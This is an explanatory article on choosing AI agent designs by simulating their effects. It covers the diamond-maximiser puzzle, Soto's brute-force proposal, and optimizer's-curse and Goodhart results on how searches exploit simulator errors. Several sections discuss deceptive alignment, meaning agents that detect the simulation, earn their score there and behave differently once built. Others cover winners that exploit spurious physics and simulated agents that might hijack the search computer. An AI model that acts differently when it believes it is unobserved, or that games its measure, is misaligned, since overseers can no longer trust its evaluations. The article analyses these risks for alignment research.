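# Selecting AI agents by their simulated effects, and the problem of unmodelled physics

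## Choosing an agent by its simulated effects

Selection by simulation is a proposed way to build an artificial agent that brings about a given result. Engineers would model the world, run every possible agent design in the model, measure how much of the desired thing each simulated future contains, and build the design that scores highest. Nobody has done this in full, because it would take far more computation than any physical machine could supply. It serves as a thought experiment in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its success depends on how closely an agent's simulated effects match its real ones, and every model of the world leaves out some physics.

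### The formal set-up

The search that compares designs is the outer optimiser. A candidate, written d, is any agent design, program or physical layout that the outer optimiser considers. The simulator is the model of the world in which each candidate runs, and the outcome measure is the rule that turns a simulated future into a number, such as the amount of diamond in it. That number is the candidate's simulated score, S(d). The outer optimiser picks the winner

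w = arg max S(d),

meaning the candidate with the highest score, and the engineers build w. What matters to them is the real outcome R(d), the amount of the intended thing that d would produce in the real world. The simulation gap is the difference S(d) − R(d). A candidate with a large positive gap does much better in the simulator than it would in reality, and a negative gap means the reverse.

Since S(d) equals R(d) plus the gap, a search that ranks candidates by S gives as much credit for a unit of gap as for a unit of real outcome. This does little harm if the gap is small everywhere. Suppose it never exceeds some amount ε, in either direction, for any candidate at all, and let b be the candidate with the best real outcome. Then R(w) is at least S(w) − ε. S(w) is at least S(b), because w won, and S(b) is at least R(b) − ε. It follows that

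R(w) ≥ R(b) − 2ε,

so the engineers lose at most twice the largest error. The guarantee requires a limit on the error for every candidate, however. A simulator can be accurate for almost all designs and badly wrong for a handful, and an exhaustive search will try the handful too.

The simulator also makes the search well defined. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on. It points out that most optimisation is a variant of arg max, which needs a function from choices to scores. A video game is such a function, with button presses as input and pixels as output, and a clever enough player can work out which presses win. An agent in the physical world has no such function. Its environment contains it, and it only ever takes one of the actions it considers, so even the meaning of "what would have happened otherwise"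 is unclear. A simulator supplies the function, because engineers can load each candidate into the same starting state and compare the simulated futures, at most one of which will actually occur.

### The diamond problem

The question grew out of a puzzle in *Diamond maximizer*, an entry by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) on the online reference site Arbital. The puzzle is to describe a program that would create as much diamond as possible if it ran on an unphysically large computer. Diamond represents human values, which nobody knows how to write down. Yudkowsky's definition counts the carbon atoms that share covalent bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms, where a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. A history of the universe is scored by the total time (strictly, the relativistic interval) that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. Yudkowsky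 concludes that the complexity of human values is only part of what makes alignment difficult, because the problem is still extremely hard with this goal.

The assumption of unlimited computing power has a similar purpose, which the essay *Unbounded analysis* explains through chess. Claude Shannon's ideal chess program searches the entire tree of legal moves. No machine could finish that search, but the program shows what playing chess well consists of. Edgar Allan Poe lived before anyone had the idea of a search tree, so he would have been confused about the nature of the task, and a faster machine would not have helped him. *Unbounded analysis* argues that the code of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would not have helped him either, because its many practical complications would have hidden the idea he lacked. If nobody can describe a program that would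 solve a problem given unlimited computing power, the obstacle is conceptual.

There is such an obstacle for diamond. The standard model of an agent with unlimited computation is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Replacing "reward" with "diamond" would require a way to count the diamonds in each hypothesis. *Ontology identification*, an essay on how to connect an agent's goal to its model of the world, explains that these hypotheses are arbitrary programs that predict AIXI's sensory input, and no general rule extracts a number of diamonds from an arbitrary program. If the agent were instead given a preference for pictures of diamonds, it would just take over its own webcam to show itself those pictures.

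One way round this is to fix the form of the model in advance, as selection by simulation with hand-written physics does. In an example from the same essay, the engineers write the physics themselves and store each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. The program can then easily count diamond by looking for type-6 objects with exactly four type-6 neighbours. This makes the outcome measure computable, but only in terms of the physics the engineers knew when they wrote the simulator.

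The diamond problem reached more people in October 2022, when the alignment researcher Vivek Hebbar set it as one of the questions for applicants who wanted to work with him and Nate Soares. *Consider trying Vivek Hebbar's alignment exercises* reproduces the question. Applicants were given infinite computing power and a diamond goal in place of human values, and had to propose a concrete scheme that results in a diamond-maximising agent. They also had to list every difficulty they noticed and imagine how the scheme had failed. Martín Soto answered that November with *Brute-forcing the universe*, which proposes simulating every possible design and building the one that yields the most diamond. The alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout took a different approach, using ordinary reward signals to train an agent to seek diamonds. In that version, the agent succeeds if it makes a great deal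 of diamond, even if it falls short of the maximum.

Both assumptions hide difficulties. The diamond goal doesn't mention people, and TurnTrout observes of the training version that the exercise doesn't count it as a failure if the AI kills everyone. An outcome measure for a goal people actually hold would be much harder to write. Assuming unlimited computation removes the most obvious obstacle to the search, the amount of computation it needs, but can also give the impression that the simulator would be perfect. Computation works out the consequences of a set of physical laws, while evidence about which laws hold has to come from observation. An engineer with unlimited computing power and the physics of 1900 could simulate that physics exactly and still predict an agent's effects wrongly.

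Yudkowsky's full problem puts the computer inside the physical world, so the program has to reason about itself and perhaps about other agents that can predict it. In a simplified version on Arbital, the computer is outside the world and faces no such predictors. He thinks the main difficulty left in that version is probably finding diamond in a model of unknown form, which AIXI also fails to do.

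### Faults in the measure, the simulator and the agent

A high score can lead to a poor real outcome because the outcome measure is wrong, the simulator is wrong, or the agent has a goal that differs from the measure. Each fault can occur without the others. Suppose the measure of diamond counts any carbon atom with four other carbon atoms within a certain distance. Carbon under enough pressure might pass that test without being diamond, both in the simulation and in the real world. Now suppose the measure is correct, but a rounding error in the simulator creates carbon atoms whenever two jets of gas collide. A design that collides jets of gas would then get credit for diamond that would not exist in the real world.

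A little algebra separates these two cases. Write M(d) for the figure that the outcome measure would return if someone applied it to the real future with d in it. Then

S(d) − R(d) = [S(d) − M(d)] + [M(d) − R(d)].

The first bracket is the error from the simulator and the second is the error from the measure. An exploit is a candidate whose high score depends on a spurious effect, which happens in the simulator but not in reality, or on a flaw in the measure.

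The agent's own goal does not appear in the equation, and some terms from earlier work help explain why. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally for options that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because the search for a good way to close bottles was done by the person who designed it. A search over designs can, however, produce a design that is itself an optimiser. The paper calls the search the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. It calls the resulting optimiser a mesa-optimiser and its criterion the mesa-objective. The paper's usual base optimiser is gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network step by step during training. Here the base optimiser is the outer optimiser, which instead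 compares finished candidates, and the base objective is the outcome measure.

Neither process puts the base objective directly into its product. Hubinger and colleagues offer, with some caution, the analogy of evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced people who may decide to have no children. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have acquired the objective of reaching doors or of reaching red things, and its record in those mazes is the same either way. They use "inner alignment" to mean making the mesa-objective match the base objective, and "outer alignment" to mean making the base objective match what the programmers intended. Deceptive alignment is their term for an extreme failure of inner alignment, in which a capable agent with a different objective behaves during training as if it shared the base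 objective. Demski and Garrabrant see the danger in any search over a space rich enough to contain agents, because an optimiser found by the search has an incentive to look aligned whatever its objective is.

An agent selected by simulation can have a mismatched goal without doing damage, as long as it behaves in reality as it did in the simulator. If the simulator were exact and covered the whole period the engineers cared about, a winner with an entirely different goal would still make the diamond it made in simulation. The goal starts to matter when reality differs from the simulator in a way that affects the agent's behaviour, as it would if the maze doors turned blue. If an agent is capable of recognition, meaning that it can tell whether it is in the simulator or the real world, any difference it can detect is enough for it to behave differently in reality.

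### How the physics can be wrong

Unmodelled physics means the real physical effects that a simulator leaves out or gets wrong. The simulator may lack a real effect, as one written in 1900 would have lacked nuclear fission. It may include a spurious effect, such as carbon appearing when jets of gas collide. Or its description of the world may be too coarse to express the goal. For example, a goal that depends on counting bonds between atoms can't be expressed in a model that has only temperatures and pressures.

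Coarseness is a matter of degree, and a description that looks fundamental in one decade may not in the next. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) traces a goal defined by temperature down to the movement of atoms, and then to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and a model may contain no reference to them. Yudkowsky's definition of diamond leaves open exactly what counts as a bond between two atoms in a quantum system. He expects any precise definition to work, as long as whatever maximises it is still recognisable as diamond.

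### A worked example

Suppose that the outer optimiser has just four candidates to choose from. The figures below are invented and stand for units of diamond.

| Candidate | Simulated score S | Real outcome R | Gap S − R |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent, which observes its surroundings and adapts its plan to them | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Exploit, which relies on a spurious effect | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Agent that makes diamond only when it judges that it is in the simulator | 80 | 0 | 80 |
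| Design that relies on a real effect missing from the simulator | 40 | 120 | −80 |

The search builds the exploit and gets no diamond. The earlier guarantee doesn't help, because the largest gap is 100 and twice that is more than any candidate could produce.

If the engineers find and remove the spurious effect, the agent that exploited it loses its score and two candidates tie at 80. In reality, one of them would make 75 units and the other none. The search ranks candidates only by score, so it cannot choose between them, and a more precise score would not help if the two behave identically in the simulator. To tell them apart, the engineers would have to look inside the candidates or change the simulation so that the second agent behaves differently.

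The design that relies on the missing effect would make the most diamond, but the search discards it whenever another design scores above 40. This error is harder to notice than the others because engineers who build the general agent may see no sign that they passed over a better design. If they built an exploit, they could see that no diamond had appeared.

### Four views of what the search would build

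A real search would cover an astronomical number of candidates, and people who have thought about it disagree about which kind would score highest. Soto expects a general agent to win even if the simulation is rough, especially if the search averages each score over perturbed simulators, which are copies of the simulator with slightly altered details. A less hopeful view is that the winner would exploit errors in the simulator, because a search that wide will find whatever errors there are. Others expect a capable agent that recognises the simulation, earns its score there, and behaves differently once it is built. The last view is that agents could arise inside the simulated universes, work out that someone outside will act on the score, and use it to influence which candidate gets built.

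## The case that a rough simulation is enough to find a general agent

In Soto's case for selection by simulation, the chosen design must fit in a box smaller than the Earth, yet fill as much of the universe as possible with diamond. He argues that such a small object has no room for the fine detail that a rough simulator would get wrong, so the winner would have to be a general agent, which he calls an artificial general intelligence (AGI).

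### Finding the right universe

Soto would base the simulator on the best available physics, using the approximate laws that scientists already apply to molecules, electricity and gravity. He does not try to model everything from elementary particles up, because physicists have no single theory that unites quantum mechanics with general relativity. Where the approximate laws depend on quantum effects, as with the vibration of a molecule, the programmers would enter the measured behaviour.

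Many possible universes obey the same laws, and the engineers need to identify the one they live in. Physicists would supply broad facts, such as that a certain region contains between five and ten billion objects that roughly resemble humans. Sensors across the Earth would supply precise readings, such as the concentration of a gas at a particular time. The computer would then take every starting state that roughly matches the early universe, run each one forward for billions of years, and discard any that contradicts the evidence. Soto expects many universes to remain. They would be almost identical near the Earth but differ in details such as the speed of a molecule three billion light years away. The computer would average the amount of diamond over them.

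If no universe survives, or the survivors differ widely, the physicists look first for faulty sensors and mistaken facts, then for errors in the laws of physics. Soto is fairly confident that they would succeed, because unlimited computing power would let them work out the consequences of any law. He expects the corrected laws to be accurate for molecules and anything larger, but he doesn't expect a final theory. He also sketches a variant in case the known laws are fundamentally wrong. In it, the computer searches a huge class of mathematical universes for any that contain the recorded sensor data, which would require far more data.

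All the evidence must come from before the computer starts work, because a simulation that ran past that moment would have to simulate the computer, which would be running the simulation, and so on without end. The evidence therefore tests the simulator only on a world without powerful AI. A simulator could match every recorded fact and still be wrong about conditions that have never occurred, which the winning agent might create.

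Coarse physics also makes diamond hard to count. Soto suggests switching to a rough atomic model wherever carbon is concentrated. If that fails, the programmers could write rules saying that a certain material becomes diamond under certain conditions. He concedes that such rules might select an agent that applies the listed process to the listed material and misses other ways of making diamond.

### The sealed box

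The endless regress returns when the computer tests candidates, because the simulated future would include the computer choosing among them. To prevent this, Soto proposes a sealed box with two compartments. One holds the computer that runs the search, and the other holds a supercomputer that has a blank memory and will become the agent. The walls are rigid and block heat and matter, so that almost no information gets out. At the end of the search, a machine writes the winning design into the blank memory, using a fixed routine that takes a fixed time. The machine and the search computer then go idle in a predetermined state. When the box opens, the supercomputer's memory is the only thing inside that depends on the result of the search.

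The computer tests each candidate as follows, starting from a time t before anyone builds the box:

1. Simulate the universe from t until the box is complete.
2. From then until the box opens, treat the inside as empty (or as the source of a weak, known field) and simulate everything else.
3. When the box opens, fill it with the physical layout that this candidate would have.
4. Continue the simulation and measure the diamond.

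It repeats this for every possible setting of the supercomputer's memory. A memory of n bits has 2ⁿ settings, which is finite, but even a thousand bits would give about 10³⁰¹ candidates.

In the third step, the contents of the box appear from nowhere, which breaks the simulated laws. Soto would smooth over the break with a coarser model of that region, averaging over the histories that could have ended with the design in place. The last step needs a choice of measure. The engineers could count the diamond at one future date, or add it up over time,

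D = ∫ m(t′) dt′,

where m is the amount of diamond at each moment and the integral runs from the opening of the box. If the simulated universe never ends, it must eventually repeat itself, because it has a finite number of states. The score would then be the total diamond over one cycle divided by the cycle's length. Soto warns that small errors could lead the simulation into a cycle that would never occur in reality.

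Arbital lists the anvil problem among the difficulties for a diamond maximiser that runs on a physical computer. An agent has this problem if it doesn't understand that damage to its hardware would stop it. If the simulated world includes the agent's hardware, selection needs no special rule against this, because a design that lets something crush its computer would make little diamond and score badly.

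Soto gives the agent no robots or internet connection. A good design would find its own means of acting on the world. If the selected agent could not, the search would have gone badly wrong, and the engineers would be glad that the machine was helpless and that they could try again.

He expects even a carefully checked simulator to contain many small errors, so each candidate also runs in perturbed simulators. To make one, the computer picks a molecule or a larger cluster at random and slightly changes one of the numbers that describe its state. If Sᵢ(d) is the candidate's score in copy i, its final score is the weighted average

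S̄(d) = Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(d),

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1 and are smaller for copies with more changes.

### Why a small box favours a general agent

Suppose, using invented figures, that the supercomputer's memory holds 10²⁰ bits and uses 100 to describe each molecule. It could describe 10¹⁸ molecules, less than a ten-thousandth of a gram of water. A design meant to make diamond across many galaxies can't contain a separate plan for each place it will reach, so it needs a method for working out plans when it gets there.

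A method like this would rely on broad facts, such as how carbon behaves and what the Earth is like. Soto argues that the simulator probably has these right even if it has the positions of distant molecules wrong. To illustrate, he imagines running the search again and counting only the diamond in the nearer half of the observable universe. He expects almost the same design to win, because either region is so much larger than the box that the best strategy is to send something that can decide on the spot.

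Perturbing the simulators also favors agents. A contraption that depends on a particular molecule being in a particular place will fail in the copies where the molecule has moved, whereas an agent that observes its surroundings before acting will do about equally well in all of them. Soto concludes that the simulator only has to reach a threshold of accuracy, beyond which more precision would add little, because the averaging is meant to blur the details. Too much precision could even be counterproductive. He grants that if the engineers knew their universe perfectly, some fixed contraption that exploited its quirks might make more diamond than any agent.

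The guarantee derived earlier required a limit on the simulation gap for every candidate. Soto hopes to do without that limit, but he still needs the general agent's own gap to be small and no candidate with a large gap to outscore it. Compactness gives good reason to believe the first condition, but it supports the second only for candidates whose errors come from stored detail.

### Whether an exploit could be short

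A limit on length certainly excludes some designs that score well without being able to adapt. A lookup table is a program that stores each input it may receive along with the right output. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates how small such a table can be. If it covers N inputs with N outputs, all of them different, it has 2N entries, and even the most efficient code needs at least

2N log₂(2N) bits

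to store them. For 1,000 inputs this comes to about 22,000 bits. A shorter program that gets all 1,000 right must be doing something other than looking up the answers. The table also grows with every new input, while a program that computes the answers stays the same length. The universe would confront Soto's agent with so many situations that no table in the box could cover them.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* points out, however, that a short program might compute the wrong function, one that happens to agree with the intended function on the inputs tested. Selection by simulation runs every test in a simulator, so a short rule that works throughout the simulator but fails in reality would pass them all.

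The rounding error that creates carbon whenever two jets of gas collide is a case of this, because the exploit is as compact and as independent of local detail as Soto expects the winner to be. An instruction to collide jets of gas takes up very little memory and refers to no particular molecule. It works as well in a distant galaxy as on Earth because the simulator applies the same faulty rule everywhere, so counting only half the universe would not affect it.

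Soto's argument is weakest where it infers that broad facts are probably true. The outer optimiser selects for high scores, and if a false regularity yields more diamond than any true one, the designs that use it score highest. This holds even if most of the broad facts in the simulator are true and a compact design picked at random would rely only on those. Soto accepts this reasoning about the outcome measure. He writes that if the measure differed even slightly from real diamond, the size of the search would put it under great adversarial pressure, and he relies on a strict definition of diamond to prevent that. A slight error in the physics would come under the same pressure, and a strict definition would not help, because the spurious carbon could form perfect diamond inside the simulation.

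Soto also suggests stopping the search at the first candidate to reach, say, 80% of the physically attainable amount of diamond, since a design that good is almost surely a general agent. A score above 100% would reveal an exploit, but an exploit that scored 90% would look like a success.

A general agent that learns by experiment might also discover the simulator's rounding error and exploit it by colliding jets of gas. A version with the trick built in would probably score slightly higher because it wouldn't need time to discover it. A general agent that uses the exploit would still be less harmful than a winner that can do nothing else, because it might notice in reality that no carbon was appearing and go back to ordinary methods.

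*Brute force searching for alignment* describes a smaller search with a similar aim, for a short program, perhaps a few pages long, that does well in many simple simulated worlds. In one of them, the program has to maximise the number of blue blocks while mirrors produce reflections that look like more blocks. The worlds are so varied that a program of that length can't store what it needs to know about each and has to learn. The proposal works only if few simple tricks succeed on toy problems and nowhere else. Soto's argument needs the equivalent condition, that few simple tricks succeed in the simulator and nowhere else.

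As a further safeguard in the smaller search, people read the winning program, try to understand why it works, and do not trust it in the meantime. Soto's winner would be a setting of a supercomputer's entire memory, which nobody could read as they would a few pages of code.

### Whether the winner has to be an agent

Soto admits that the search might not produce an agent at all, because it returns whatever physical layout leads to the most diamond. In an example he calls absurd, the winning layout is a pattern that makes any human who sees it care only about diamonds and become intelligent enough to spread humanity across the galaxy. He would be content with such a winner as long as the diamond appeared. But his argument that the diamond would appear in reality relies on the winner being able to adapt to whatever the simulator got wrong.

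*Agency in Conway's Game of Life* (Flint, 2021) raises the same issue in a much simpler world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Flint asks whether someone who chose the starting pattern in one corner, covering less than a trillionth of the grid, could make the whole grid eventually look like a smiley face if the rest started out random. He suggests that an AI built out of cells might be able to do this. His "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern with this much control over a far larger region must get it through perception, cognition and action that are recognisably like an AI's.

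A commenter who writes as itaibn0 disagreed. Random cells in the Game of Life settle into much the same debris everywhere, so a single method of clearing it would work across the whole grid. Finding that method might take great intelligence, but a pattern could carry it out without being intelligent. Nobody knew whether such a method existed, although another commenter, Dave Greene, reported that experiments up to October 2021 had made it look much more likely. Flint replied that he doubted anything in the real universe could direct the distant future without being intelligent. The real universe is more varied, and itaibn0 agreed that intelligence is valuable for dealing with things as different as stars and raindrops, but expected less-than-human intelligence to be enough if life is rare.

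If the goal is to make diamond, the unintelligent option might be a machine that copies itself and turns carbon into diamond by a fixed routine. It could make a great deal, but the outer optimiser selects the highest score, so a general agent would still win if adapting to each place produced even slightly more. This is a good answer to anyone who expects a simple machine to win, but it doesn't rule out an exploit of the simulation that scores higher than both.

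John Wentworth proposed a related conjecture in 2022. According to *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem*, a system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of states very probably contains a model of the world and a process that searches for plans. Readers suggested possible exceptions, including a virus that leaves a whole population coughing and a computer that waits 24 hours and then takes over machines across the internet through an unknown flaw in Linux. Neither makes plans, and one reader remarked that a flaw of this kind is much simpler than a human who wants to take over the internet.

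Others replied that these examples aren't robust, because immune systems adapt to the virus, people invent vaccines, and somebody eventually patches Linux. The same reply applies to viruses and software in Soto's simulator, since the simulated humans would fight back as real ones would. But it doesn't apply to errors in the simulator itself, such as the rounding error that creates carbon, because nobody inside the simulation can patch them.

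A theorem could settle how far compactness leads to agents, but nobody has proved one. The nearest formal version of Soto's set-up is in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, from a 2024 project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. It defines a policy as anything that receives observations and returns actions. The plan is to run every policy in every environment of some class, keep the ones that perform well, and remove any whose description is too long, which excludes lookup tables. The length limit can't be too tight, since no ten-line program will do well at anything difficult. Ideally, a formula would then give the least agent structure a policy could have, based on its length, running time and performance. Agent structure would mean a model of the world, a way to plan and a representation of what the agent values. The project described this hoped-for result but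 had not yet defined the main terms, and it left open the possibility that some policies perform perfectly with no agent structure.

According to the project, the environments must be diverse because a policy could otherwise succeed in all of them without a model or a plan. For example, if every environment is a maze without loops, a policy can always get out by following the left wall, which is a very short rule. Soto's perturbed universes differ in the states of their molecules but share the same laws, so a short rule that suits those laws could do well in all of them.

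### Soto's estimates and what he takes from the exercise

Soto puts the chance of his plan going as described at practically zero, and relies on the general agent to cope with whatever turns out to be wrong. If the problems he discusses were the only important ones, he would give the method about a 30% chance of working. He thinks it highly likely that he has missed others, so he puts the overall chance at no more than 15%. These two figures imply at most an even chance that no further problem would defeat the method. Both are personal judgements with no calculation behind them, and they already allow for the problem that worries him most, that an agent inside one of the simulations might hijack the computer.

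Soto doesn't claim that the method could be useful in practice, since it depends entirely on unlimited computation. He concludes that the size of the search is itself a danger, because among enough complex programs, some will be able to subvert whoever is running the search. People who build a powerful AI face a similar problem on a practical scale. They can't examine all the consequences of building it, so they would like to delegate that job to a more powerful searcher, which will exploit any mistake in the goal they give it. Soto hopes for methods that are powerful enough to do the searching and simple enough for people to specify the goal correctly, but he is unsure whether any exist.

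Soto also has doubts about the diamond puzzle. Whether a solution works can depend on details the puzzle leaves open, such as whether the engineers may use the computer more than once and whether the computer is a physical object. His own plan treats the computer as physical by sealing it in a box to keep it from disturbing the world, but it also assumes the computer has unlimited speed and memory, which no physical object could have. He worries that researchers who get used to combining such assumptions may bring faulty intuitions to their work on real AI.

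## The case that the search finds errors in the simulator

A search that picks the highest of many imperfect scores tends to pick one that is too high, even if the simulator overrates candidates no more often than it underrates them. So the case against selection by simulation doesn't depend on a flaw as crude as the invented jets of gas that create carbon, which careful engineers might find and remove. Whether the highest-scoring candidate is still a good design depends on how the errors vary from one candidate to another.

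### The optimizer's curse

Write e(d) for the simulation gap of candidate d, so that

S(d) = R(d) + e(d).

The engineers don't know the errors, but suppose they have good reason to think that each candidate's error is zero on average. Let b again be the candidate with the best real outcome and w the winner, and let E[ ] mean the average over all the errors the simulator might have. Whatever the errors are, w scores at least as high as b, because it won. The average score of b is simply R(b), because its error averages zero. And no candidate has a better real outcome than b. Therefore

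E[S(w)] ≥ E[S(b)] = R(b) ≥ E[R(w)].

On average, the winner's score is at least as high as its real outcome. The average is strictly higher if an error could lift another candidate's score above that of the candidate with the best real outcome. Although errors average zero overall, winning is evidence that a candidate's own error was positive.

The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The optimizer's curse* (2006). In one example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With 30 such options, the average is about 2. The disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart, because the errors are then less likely to change which option has the highest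 estimate. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some figures that had come from a faulty simulation, and the corrected figures show the same pattern.

The candidates in a real search would differ in their real outcomes too. Suppose that R and e are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution across the candidates, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the engineers know only that a candidate scored s, they have no reason to credit the real outcome with more of that score than the error, because the two have the same distribution. Each accounts for half of it on average:

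E[R | S = s] = s/2.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, so the average highest of n scores is √2 times the average highest of n standard normal draws. This gives the following figures.

| Candidates searched | Winner's score | Winner's real outcome | Real outcome with an exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

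Half of every winning score is error, and the gap between the score and the real outcome grows as the engineers search more. But the real outcome also improves, so they still gain by searching more. With a worse simulator, it only improves more slowly. If the errors had three times the standard deviation of the real outcomes, the best of a million candidates would score about 15.4 and have a real outcome of about 1.5, which is better than nine designs in ten. If a simulator's errors were like this, Soto would be right that a rough simulator is good enough.

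Smith and Winkler propose adjusting each estimate by Bayes' rule, which here means halving every score. Halving removes the disappointment but doesn't change the ranking, so the engineers build the same candidate with lower expectations. In other cases, the adjustment can lead to a better choice. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A candidate that scores 9.3 almost certainly has a true value of −0.7, since the only alternative is an extremely improbable 19.3. A candidate that scores −8 is the better choice because its true value is almost certainly 2.

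The adjustment works only if the engineers' assumptions are right about what kinds of error their physics contains and how often each occurs. Knowing this comes close to knowing the physics they left out. Demski and Garrabrant also question whether any prior assumptions could anticipate the faults in proposals that a search has optimised to look good under those same assumptions.

### Errors with heavy tails

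A draw from a normal distribution exceeds the average by more than five standard deviations only about once in 3.5 million times. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so a single draw can be far larger than all the others. Financial gains and losses are heavy-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out what heavy tails do to selection. They were studying the training of language models on human ratings, where a learned reward stands in for true quality, but two of their theorems apply to any search that keeps only candidates scoring above a threshold t. Both assume that R and e are independent. In the notation used here:

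- If e is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed) and R has a finite average and a sufficiently lighter tail, then E[R | S ≥ t] approaches E[R] as t rises.
- If the tail of e is so light that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) tends to zero, and R has a finite average and no upper limit, then E[R | S > t] grows without limit.

They call the first result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A moderate threshold can still select better designs, but if the engineers set it high enough, the designs that pass will be hardly better on average than designs picked at random.

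The two results differ because the most likely cause of a very high score depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normal, the real outcome and the error are most likely both fairly high, whereas if they are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause is an enormous error with an ordinary real outcome.

Suppose R is still a standard normal variable and the errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with a tail that shrinks only as 1/x³. The best of 1,000 candidates then has an average score of about 14 and an average real outcome of about 0.35. For the best of a million, the score rises to about 140 and the real outcome falls to about 0.035. A search of only a hundred candidates would give a better real outcome than either.

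The matter within reach sets a physical limit on how much diamond can be made. This gives R the lightest possible tail, so any subexponential error would satisfy the first theorem's condition on the tails. The second theorem needs a small change, because with very light-tailed errors R would rise towards the physical limit instead of growing forever.

Errors in a simulator could easily have heavy tails if they involve growth. Suppose a spurious effect lets a machine copy itself at a false rate g, so that after time T the amount of false diamond is proportional to exp(gT). If g is normally distributed across designs, then exp(gT) follows a lognormal distribution, which Kwa and colleagues list as subexponential. Genuine copying would grow similarly until it ran out of matter, a limit that might not apply to false copying.

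Samples may not reveal the tail. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. They scored 30,000 random texts and 16,000 texts written by a language model, and most of the score distributions looked roughly normal. A computer search for texts with unusually high rewards also found no extreme scores. But there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of the length they searched, and they could not rule out extreme scores among those they didn't try. The outer optimiser tries every candidate, so a few thousand sampled errors with no extreme values would be weak evidence about the error in the candidate it selects.

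*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that which form applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure. Under the weak form, the selected design would be no better than one picked at random, and under the strong form it would be worse.

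### Errors that depend on the design

We have no good reason to expect a simulator's errors to be independent of the real outcomes, because a design's error comes from what the design does. A design that uses ordinary chemistry may have almost no error, while one that uses a spurious effect may have a huge error. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models that seemed to have light tails, and they use such dependence to explain why earlier experiments had still found true quality falling under heavy optimisation.

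One of their examples shows that dependence can do this even when errors average zero at every level of real outcome. Real outcomes follow a standard normal distribution. Candidates with a real outcome between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the simulator scores all other candidates without error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from the error-prone group, because a large error is far more common than an equally large real outcome. The winner's real outcome will very probably be no higher than 1, however high its score.

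The turning point can come early or very late. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies a small-scale relative of the outer optimiser, in which a language model produces N answers and a scorer picks one. Suppose that the correct answers have normal scores with average μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the wrong ones have a lower average μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂. More samples help at first and then do harm. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

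n* = exp[(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 2(σ₂ − σ₁)²].

If honest simulated designs average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and exploits average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, the formula gives an n* of about 90. If the exploits' standard deviation were 1.5, n* would be about 66 million. In the second case, engineers who tested the simulator with searches of a thousand candidates would rarely see an exploit win and might conclude that a larger search was safe.

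Light-tailed errors do not protect the engineers if high errors tend to occur with low real outcomes. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses such a case. In that case, stronger selection drives the true goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. A simulator could produce the same relationship between errors and outcomes because matter and energy are limited, so a design that uses them to collide jets of gas has less left for making real diamond.

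### Rare exploits

An exploit may also be absent from nearly every design and decisive in the few that have it. Suppose that one candidate in a million is an exploit and that it outscores everything else. A search of n candidates drawn at random includes at least one exploit with probability

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

This probability is 0.1% for a search of 1,000 designs, about 63% for a million, and more than 99.99% for ten million. The search of 1,000 would almost always return a design that doesn't exploit an error in the simulator, and the engineers couldn't tell from its results what the larger search would find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that whether sampling from a language model finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's probability and the number of samples.

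*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) analyses a toy problem of this type, in which a filter occasionally lets unsafe answers through. Safe answers have a true value of 0.8. The unsafe answers that pass the filter are rare and have a true value of 0.2, but the errors in their estimated values have a much heavier upper tail. The procedure picks an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time when it has one candidate to choose from and 99.96% of the time when it has 8,192. The average true value falls from about 0.786 to 0.200 as a result.

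Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart, and treat the optimizer's curse as a separate, milder kind that they call regressional. In an extremal failure, strong optimisation moves from ordinary cases, where the score correlated with the goal, to cases where it doesn't. They consider this harder to anticipate because the measure may show no fault under weaker optimisation.

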